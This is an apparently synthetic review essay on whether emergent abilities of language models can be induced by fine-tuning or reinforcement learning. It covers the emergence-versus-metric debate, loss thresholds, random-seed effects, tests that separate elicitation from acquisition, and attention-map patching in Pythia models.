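# Whether emergent abilities of language models can be induced directly by training

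## Emergent abilities, fine-tuning and what it means to induce an ability

Large language models learn by predicting text, and in the process they gain abilities that nobody deliberately trained them to have. Researchers call these abilities emergent when small models lack them and large models have them. A developer who wants such an ability can build a larger model and see whether it appears. The developer can also try to induce the ability, which means training a model specifically on an ability it does not reliably show. Whether this works, and what the training produces when it seems to work, varies considerably between abilities.

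In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, planted concepts in the internal workings of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected anything. The best of them noticed and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey guessed that a little explicit training might even out the differences between models, but left the question open. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) asked whether a small model could learn the task from examples. After training, the model did well on the test, but it is much harder to say whether it had learned to notice its own internal state or something easier that earns the same score.

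### What counts as emergent

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition still in use. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Size usually means the number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. As size increases, performance stays at chance level up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the definition and includes the objection that the suddenness may come from the choice of score.

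"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives arithmetic as one example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected its architecture was at fault. Google's PaLM later passed at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed.

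The two thresholds for arithmetic suggest that emergence depends on more than model size, and Wei and colleagues agreed. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and a LaMDA model, both more than twice as large, did not. Better training data may be the reason. Instruction following is a closer precedent for inducing an ability by training. The first attempt to train models to follow written instructions helped only those with 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon induced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The question of whether anything can substitute for scale is about as old as the term "emergent abilities". In *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Wei and Bommasani asked, "Are there ways to unlock such abilities other than scaling?"

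The interest is partly about safety. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) noted that a model's average error on text falls smoothly as developers add data, parameters and computation, but particular abilities can improve suddenly. Developers can plan a budget around the smooth curve. By contrast, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion model managed 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a given day. A dangerous ability could appear just as suddenly, with no warning in smaller models. Because people can put any question to a model, its developer may release it without having asked the one that would reveal the danger. Wei made a similar point in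 *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, noting that the full range of emergent abilities is unknown because nobody has tested every task.

A case from April 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell which abilities were a surprise. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable computer networks, a step up from earlier models. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspected that the jump came more from explicit reinforcement learning than from scale or a research breakthrough. The two accounts differ on whether the skill was a by-product of other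 training or was induced deliberately.

### How training changes a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model works through a very large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and one eighth gives 3 bits. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss, called the pretraining loss. A lower pretraining loss roughly indicates a more capable model. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* why this simple task teaches a model so much. Internet text records the results of people arguing, calculating and recalling facts, so a model that predicts the text better also models those results better.

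Few-shot prompting does not train the model. The user puts a few worked examples before a new question, and the model continues the pattern with its weights unchanged. Many of the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues list are abilities to do a task under few-shot prompting.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights. The developer collects inputs with the desired outputs and trains the pretrained model to make those outputs more probable. In a simple case, Fonseca Rivera fine-tuned a model to report concepts injected into its activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, activations change from one text to the next. To get a vector for a concept such as "castle", Fonseca Rivera recorded the activations produced by a request to talk about castles and subtracted the average for 32 everyday things such as tables and chairs. Adding that vector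 to the activations while the model processes a different text injects the concept. Each training example paired a question about injected thoughts with the right answer, which was the concept's name if one had been injected and a denial if not. The examples were split equally between the two cases.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a less demanding method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices beside them. In DeepSeek-7B, the model Fonseca Rivera used, a typical weight matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and contains nearly 17 million numbers. The LoRA adapter for such a matrix is the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096, which together contain about 262,000 numbers. The whole adapter had about 31 million trained weights, or 0.45% of the total.

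Preference optimization starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. The common version, DPO, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse, so training also includes examples of what to avoid. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model tries a problem many times, a program checks each result (a sum, say, or code that must run), and training reinforces the attempts that pass. This method doesn't need anyone to supply a good answer.

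### Elicitation, acquisition and narrow substitutes

A model that fails a test, goes through one of these procedures and then passes may have had the ability all along. Getting a model to use an ability it already has is called elicitation, and prompts can sometimes do this without training. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 32 billion parameters a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, and its sensitivity to injected concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9% with no change to its weights. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release. A low score before training is therefore weak evidence that the ability is absent. DeepSeek-7B scored near zero before Fonseca Rivera's training, but it typically refused to answer on the grounds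 that AI models cannot detect thoughts, so we can infer little from that score about what it could have done.

Alternatively, the training may have given the model an ability it lacked, which is acquisition. It is tempting to read the difference off the method, with supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that this does not work. Worked solutions from a stronger model can carry behaviour that the student would never have produced alone, so fine-tuning on them can create an ability. Reinforcement learning, for its part, often includes a penalty for straying from the pretrained model, and in that case the ideal result has the form

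$$q^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability that the model gave answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before training, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward only multiplies the probability each answer already had. If a model gets a problem right once in 1,000 tries before training, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the trained model is right about 13% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$ and about 96% at $\beta = 0.1$. The model could already produce every right answer before training, even though the increase looks like the sudden arrival of an ability.

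Whether an ability is "within reach" of a model depends on how many attempts the model gets. A language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu ask what it can produce in practice, with a limited number of attempts. One measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. A model that fails a problem in one attempt may solve it within a thousand, so the number of attempts allowed affects whether training counts as elicitation or acquisition. The distinction is probably a matter of degree. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that a model learned the code numbers of medical terms fastest when it already partly knew them.

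The model may also have learned a narrow substitute that passes the test without the ability. The crudest substitute is a memorised answer. Kearns describes models that score well because the test questions were in their training data, and studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem drastically changed the results. People who rely on a model care whether it can do mathematics, and a score is only evidence of that. In a subtler case, Fonseca Rivera grants that the trained model may be translating a disturbance in its activations into the most likely noun, without registering anything about its own state. Whether this counts as introspection depends on what one means by the word, which further training runs will not settle.

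### Checks on what training produced

The most familiar check is to test the model on material kept out of training. Fonseca Rivera trained on 40 concepts and tested on 20 others, among them "volcano" and "octopus", so the model cannot have succeeded by memorising a list. Such a test shows more the further the test material is from the training material. All 60 concepts were single nouns and all the vectors were made the same way, so success on the 20 shows that the skill extends to new words, but not that the model could report a state that arose during its ordinary operation.

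When testing whether a model can detect something, false positives matter as much as hits, because a model that always answers yes never misses. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore subtracts the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections. One fine-tuned version of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B scored minus 11.5 percentage points, meaning it reported injections more often when there were none. This measure can still miss a bias that the injection itself causes. *Introspection or entropy?* found that injecting a concept into open models also pushed them towards "yes" when asked whether the Earth is flat. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that the push was almost identical for the question about injected thoughts and for a factual question whose answer is no, with a correlation of 0.999. To detect this bias, researchers need to ask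 unrelated questions during the injection, because it doesn't appear in trials without one.

The cost of the training is evidence too. Drawing out an existing ability should take little information and building a new one should take more, and Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a quantity:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = (\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n) - n\,L_{\text{final}}$$

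Here $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$ are the model's losses on the $n$ training answers, each measured just before the model learns from that answer. $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples, so the subtracted term is its expected total loss on $n$ such examples. The difference is the information that training moved into the weights and that helps with new cases. For example, if the loss falls from 2 bits per answer to 0.5 over 1,000 examples, the total depends on when it falls. It is 15 bits if the drop comes right after the tenth example and about 750 if the drop is spread evenly over all 1,000, even though the two finished models could have identical scores.

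*Bits That Count* applied the measure to real models and found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, in many cases only a few bits from a single example. Elicitation can also require few trained parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Fonseca Rivera's 31 million trained parameters are more than enough for either elicitation or acquisition, so we can't tell from their number which one occurred.

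Even if a model learns an ability with little training, though, it may not have had the ability already. A model that has merely picked up the expected answer format also improves quickly, and some behaviours are easy for any model to learn. To address the second problem, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a small random fraction of a model's weights, divides the resulting score by the score from training all the weights, and compares this ratio with the ratio for similar models believed to lack the behaviour. If those models learn just as easily, the ease of learning is not evidence that the behaviour was already there. Whether a model already has an ability also matters for safety because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, people with few resources may be able to unlock a dangerous ability that is already there.

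Inducing one ability may also weaken others. *RL's Razor* (2025) tested fine-tuned models on standard benchmarks unrelated to the new task and counted any drop as forgetting. Developers can usually get more of the new skill by accepting more forgetting, so it compared dozens of training settings, and reinforcement learning gave a better trade-off than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same in Llama and Qwen models, and traced it to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own outputs as training data. The gap may be smaller than these results suggest, because *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate (smaller steps when adjusting the weights) causes little forgetting for comparable gains on the new task. Its comparison is with a self-distillation method, so reinforcement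 learning may still have some advantage, but heavy forgetting after fine-tuning could be due to the training settings.

Finally, researchers can look inside the model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measured how far training had degraded the internal circuits of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters; supervised fine-tuning taught the new task faster but did more damage. An older experiment shows that behaviour alone can be misleading. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) fine-tuned models until they almost stopped producing stories with a twist. Simple classifiers could still detect the twist feature in the activations, and reverse fine-tuning easily restored the ability. Similarly, when training induces an ability, finding that the mechanism behind it already existed would suggest elicitation, while finding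 that it formed during training would suggest acquisition. Fonseca Rivera did not identify the mechanism in DeepSeek-7B, which is one reason it is still unclear what that model learned.

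## How far sudden appearance is an effect of measurement

A small model that scores near zero on a test may lack the ability completely, or it may nearly have it but get no credit for partial success. In the second case, much less training is needed to produce the ability. The usual graph of an emergent ability, a flat line followed by a steep climb, fits either case. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how many of these climbs are due to the scoring rather than the models.

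### A smooth gain that looks like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, trace many emergent abilities to the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. They begin with the average loss per token, which falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration they let it follow a power law in the number of parameters $N$, with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$. A model's chance $p$ of getting a single token right then rises smoothly too:

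$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Suppose a task needs an answer of $L$ tokens, such as a sum with $L$ digits, and the metric gives a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^L$$

If a model gets each token right independently with probability $p$, its chance of producing a fully correct five-token answer is $p^5$, which is about 3% at $p = 0.5$, 33% at $p = 0.8$, and 77% at $p = 0.95$. The expected number of wrong tokens, $5(1-p)$, falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25 over the same three values. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly when measured by fully correct answers, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With 20 tokens, the chance of a fully correct answer is about 1% at $p = 0.8$ and 36% at $p = 0.95$.

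The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A forgotten carry can make two digits of a sum wrong. But they need the formula only to give the rough shape of the curve.

Sudden gains on multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is a single letter. The usual metric gives a point if the model assigns the right option a higher probability than any other. A model that raises the right option from 20% to 35% still scores zero if a wrong option stays at 40%, then gets the full point once the right option passes it. The Brier score is a continuous alternative. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better.

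Small tests can also produce a flat line. If a model answers one question in 1,000 correctly and the test has 100 questions, the model has a 90% chance of scoring zero. If a researcher plots only a few large models, the climb looks steeper than it would with more models in between.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this on the GPT-3 family, using the four sizes that OpenAI then offered, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. When they scored the answers by accuracy, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with model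 size. With many more test questions, accuracy was above chance for even the smallest models and fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ implies.

For arithmetic, this is good evidence. It also suggests another way to read the three-digit addition scores from Ganguli and colleagues. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the rise from under 1% to 8% and then 80% corresponds to a rise in accuracy per digit from at most 22% to 43% and then 93%. That gain is still large, but it is less sudden.

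The next test used BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks scored with many metrics. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, two metrics accounted for over 92% of the cases: exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score. If the jumps reflected changes in the models, other reasonable metrics should have shown them too. Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public, jumped on several tasks under the multiple-choice score, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Chance may explain some of the remaining cases, since a few curves will look sudden among 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families.

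Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created emergent abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply at a particular size. They also trained networks to classify handwritten characters, and a jump appeared when a sequence counted as correct only if every character in it was classified correctly. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not which jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of them did, and their paper states that language models may have genuine emergent abilities.

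### Wei's replies

Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but doesn't think this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would be weak evidence of whether the model can add. Wei's argument seems right about what users need, but it matters less for whether abilities can be induced, because a model that gets four digits out of five right is a promising candidate for training even if it is a poor calculator.

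Wei's second reply is that a smooth metric would be very useful if it could predict the one people care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In the original work on emergence, Wei and colleagues had already seen the loss on the right answers improve in small models whose accuracy was still at chance, but this hadn't let them forecast when accuracy would rise.

Some tasks show a sharp change even under a softer metric. Wei notes that when models convert words into phonetic symbols, the loss itself has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend, and that on some BIG-Bench tasks several partial-credit metrics rise sharply at the same model size as accuracy. Wei also answers two objections to the graphs. The jump is still visible when model size is plotted on a linear axis instead of a logarithmic one. Wei grants that a graph with enough model sizes might show a continuous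 curve, but argues that someone who had seen only the flat stretch still could not predict the climb. GPT-4's loss on some evaluations could be predicted from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but Wei points to other behaviours that are unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

Later work has partly answered the challenge about prediction by applying the large-test-set argument in practice. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a method called PassUntil estimates very small success rates precisely enough for researchers to predict a larger model's chance of solving a given problem from the results of small models.

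Progress on multiple-choice tests has been harder to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions through each step of the scoring in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, they started with the log-probability of the right answer among everything the model might write next. For about 90% of questions, this correlated strongly (above 0.75) with the computation used in training. When they compared the right answer only with the other options, the share fell to 40%. Switching to the Brier score did not help, and accuracy made things worse. Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the probability of the right answer doubles from 10% to 20% while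 that of a wrong option rises from 5% to 30%, the model is more likely to produce the right answer than before, but it now ranks the wrong option higher. Schaeffer had earlier proposed continuous metrics as the way to make progress look smooth, but these results show that a continuous metric doesn't make multiple-choice results predictable.

### Jumps that survive continuous metrics

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested each one on 12 benchmarks repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, and 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch, followed the same curves.

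On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token (3.2 bits), and then climbed. The four were MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects; C-Eval, its Chinese counterpart; GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition also covers well-trained small models that beat much larger ones, such as the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

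Du and colleagues then checked whether the threshold came from the metric. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability that the models gave the right option also stayed flat until the loss fell to the same threshold, and then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this does not show the models were getting better at the task. On questions with four options, a model that always answers A with complete confidence scores 1.5 on average, and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has become less confident in its guesses.

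The same point weakens the LaMDA result. Du and colleagues calculated the score expected from guessing on the four LaMDA tasks and found that only the largest model beat it. If so, the smooth curves mostly tracked models that did worse than guessing, and the ability still appeared only in the largest model. Their calculation assumes that the published scores had been divided by the number of options, so it isn't conclusive, but an independent result supports the same conclusion. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, showed a threshold under both accuracy and a continuous metric based on log-probabilities.

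In these curves, scores stay at chance until the loss falls to a certain level, then rise gradually. This is stronger evidence that abilities are unpredictable than that they arrive all at once, since nobody could have foreseen the rise from the flat part of the curve. The threshold of 2.2 isn't universal, because it depends on the training text and on how the developer divides text into tokens. In Snell and colleagues' models, MMLU and GSM8K scores began to rise at different losses, about 1.81 and 1.98, whereas in Du and colleagues' models they began to rise at the same loss.

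### Models that differ only in luck

Both sides usually plot results from only one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights and the order of the data. On several tasks, the copies split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, with few in between.

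Two of the tasks were simple enough that hundreds of small models could be trained on them from scratch. In one, the model had to count from one number to another. It was trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds at each model size. In the other, it was trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer in reverse order with position markers as hints, and tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds. To succeed, a model has to learn a procedure that works beyond the lengths it was trained on.

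For addition, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain model size. But the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually with size, and so did the average score of those runs. A researcher who trains one model per size will mostly get the most common result, and will therefore see a jump even though the chance of success changes smoothly. In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues could pick one random seed whose scores rose almost in a straight line with size and another whose scores jumped, with otherwise identical training.

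In the addition task, no model succeeded until it had at least three layers (the processing stages a text passes through) or, in the experiments that varied width, two attention heads per layer (the parts that let a model look back at earlier tokens). A group of successful models appeared abruptly at that size. One-layer models never learned to count beyond the practised length, however wide they were, although they were nearly perfect within it. So there is a minimum capacity, but it can be well below the size at which most runs succeed, which is where the threshold would appear to be in a single series of models.

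Zhao and colleagues also checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups. They averaged a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst token of each answer, over the test and still found the two groups.

The third task used real language models. Training a large model from scratch dozens of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this with 80 seeds per mixture for the model with 0.5 billion parameters:

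| Share of MMLU questions in training | Result on MMLU for the 0.5-billion model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near zero |
| 10% | One group near zero, another at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | All runs at around 25% or above |

With 10% MMLU questions in the training data, all runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or higher, so a larger model and more relevant data had a similar effect. The runs also split into two groups by their loss on the test questions. However, guessing among four options gives 25%. The two groups differed mostly in whether the model had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions at all, which few people would call a new intellectual ability. The experiment also altered an already trained model, so it can't show how often ordinary pretraining runs would split this way.

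The fourth task is closer to a real ability because it tests a rule of English grammar. The models learned to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. An English speaker turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fit both rules. Three-layer models clustered around 70% on the test sentences, applying neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

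*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from ordinary pretraining. It used the open Pythia models, which come in ten differently seeded versions at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some versions at the smaller sizes never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, but all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models tended to learn it earlier. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next, so an all-or-nothing metric can't be the cause. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the jumps to the model learning where to direct its attention.

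An ability that depends on chance in this sense may still be predictable once a run is under way. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in seed. In each model, an attention head that looks at the previous token formed about 975 steps before the model learned to copy repeated sequences. The models learned to copy in almost exactly the same order as their heads formed. A rule based on the training loss gave only about 50 steps of warning. The models were tiny and the ability was a single, well-understood one, but in this case the hidden progress was real and the test scores were no useful guide to its timing.

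### The dispute in 2026

The literature has moved towards a mix of the two original positions. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude that carefully chosen metrics reduce but don't eliminate the irregularity of test results, and they cite Du and Zhao for what remains. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also treats extrapolation as an unsolved problem, even with careful metrics.

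Performance can also scale irregularly without any sudden jump. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, fell with scale, went up and down, or showed no trend. Some curves changed shape with details of the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores improved smoothly in one set of models but went up and down in another, and the two studies differed in ways that included the number of answer options.

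Some of Wei's best examples of emergence are U-shaped curves, in which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. Wei doubted that another metric could smooth these out. Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the metric. As their counting models got wider, average performance followed a U-shaped curve, but the runs that succeeded kept improving throughout. The average dipped only because a smaller share of runs succeeded. Nobody has trained the large models Wei had in mind enough times to find out whether the same is true of them.

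The findings on loss and on seeds still conflict. Du and colleagues argue that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, at least when they share the same training data. Zhao and colleagues found that the training loss of their models formed a single smooth cluster while the loss on MMLU split into several, so models with nearly the same overall loss could differ in whether they had a particular skill. I think both can be right about different ranges of scale. The Pythia results suggest this, because the probability of success approaches 1 as models grow, after which the seed stops mattering for that skill. Du and colleagues also trained only one model at each of their three main sizes, so their curves would not have shown a split.

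*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends several checks before an ability is called emergent. Researchers should try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompt, and look for internal changes that come before the visible jump. Zhao's results are a reason to also train the model more than once.

### What each account predicts for training

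If a jump comes from the metric, a small model already has much of what it needs, and training should amplify it with relatively little effort. In the five-token example, raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.95 takes accuracy from about a third to over three quarters. Partial success before training would be a sign of this, such as answers with most digits right or an occasional correct answer among many samples. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards depends on such occasional correct answers. Gains that build on partial success would mostly count as elicitation.

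If a loss threshold remains under continuous metrics, there is less reason to expect direct training to work. A model whose loss is still above the threshold shows little sign of the right answer in its probabilities, so training has to teach it something it didn't learn in pretraining. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a task moves its threshold to weaker models, so lowering pretraining loss is not the only way to help. Pretraining loss may predict what a model can do from a few examples in a prompt but not what it could learn from a few thousand in training.

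If an ability depends on luck, a developer can try to improve the odds. More relevant data did this for the Qwen models, and better training settings might do it too. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to such settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer can also train several times and keep the best model. If each run has a 30% chance of success, five runs give an 83% chance of at least one success. Repeated training is affordable for a small model or a LoRA adapter but very expensive for pretraining a large model. It doesn't work below the minimum capacity, where the chance of success is zero.

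Repeating the training with different seeds would also help distinguish the accounts. If training amplifies a smooth hidden improvement, the runs should end with similar scores. If it changes the odds of a discrete discovery, some runs should succeed and others fail. In that case, one failed attempt to induce an ability would be weak evidence that the model cannot learn it.

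## Copying and completing patterns: supplying the attention pattern an ability needs

Copying is the best understood of the abilities that a model either learns or fails to learn. A model given "a b c a b" should predict "c" next, and researchers know which internal parts produce that prediction. They can therefore supply the missing part and test whether the model can then copy, an experiment that is not yet possible for most abilities.

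### How two attention heads copy a sequence

Attention is the step at which a language model moves information between the tokens of a text. In each attention head, every token $i$ has a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_i$, both computed from its activations. The weight that token $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$ depends on how well query and key match (up to a scaling constant):

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

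The weights for each token add up to 1, and the head passes on information from the other tokens in those proportions. The full table of weights is the head's attention map. Early in training the weights are roughly equal, but many abilities need a sparse pattern, with nearly all the weight on one or a few tokens.

Copying needs two attention patterns in sequence. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trace them through the example "a b c a b" in *What Survives the Reset*. A previous-token head attends to the token just before each position, so the position of "c" comes to hold the information "preceded by b". In a later layer, the query of a copying head, known in the literature as an induction head, matches that information at the final "b". The head then attends to "c" and raises its probability as the next token. This mechanism does not depend on what the tokens mean, so it also continues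 random strings. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), a single layer is not enough because "c" and the second "b" share no information until the first head has added "preceded by b" to the position of "c".

### Patching attention maps into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues used the differently seeded Pythia models to test whether models lack an ability because they lack the attention pattern it needs. Each model comes with 154 saved checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. For copying, the prompt was a sequence of numbers from 1 to 9 followed by the same sequence up to 8, and the ability counted as present once "9" was the most probable next token. They used a binary search to find when the ability emerged, testing a checkpoint in the middle of the run, keeping the half in which the change must lie, and repeating. This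 takes about eight tests per run instead of 154. The search works only if a model doesn't lose the ability after gaining it, and they checked that this held.

The search ends with two neighbouring checkpoints, an earlier one that fails and a later one that succeeds. Baherwani and colleagues ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded every head's attention map. They then ran it through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's map at a time with the recorded one, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token. They excluded heads that had only moved attention weight onto the first token of the prompt, a common change that has little to do with the task. Finally, they replaced the maps of the top heads together, up to 16 of them.

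With those maps, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance without any change to its weights. Replacing more heads gave a larger increase, so no single head was responsible. In the copying task, two of the top heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to recognisable previous-token and copying patterns. Patching also worked for completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out that Mary receives something when John is the giver.

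This is good evidence that attention was the last thing missing. But the earlier checkpoint was usually only 1,000 steps behind the later one in a run of 143,000, so a much earlier checkpoint might lack other things too. The patched attention maps also came from a single prompt, and the researchers chose the heads for their effect on that same prompt. Within a run, the ability emerged at somewhat different times for different examples of a task. In the 410-million-parameter models, the top 16 heads for two copying examples overlapped by about 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance, which suggests a partly shared mechanism. In the terms used earlier, patching elicits a nearly complete ability without changing the weights.

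### Biasing attention during training

Gopalani and Hu (2025) tested this idea during training in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. They trained one-layer models to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Ordinarily the loss stays flat for a while and then drops suddenly. Multiplying the attention on the correct pairs by 10 from the start made the models learn sooner, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made them learn much later. The plateau disappeared when they gave a new model the attention and embedding weights from a trained model. Using trained weights for the other layers, or for the embeddings alone, didn't help.

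Baherwani and colleagues applied a similar bias to harder tasks. In the sparse linear map, the input is a string $x$ of $S$ random bits, and each output bit says whether a fixed, hidden subset of $s$ input bits contains an odd number of ones. Writing the subsets as the rows of a matrix $A$ of zeros and ones, the output is

$$y = Ax \bmod 2$$

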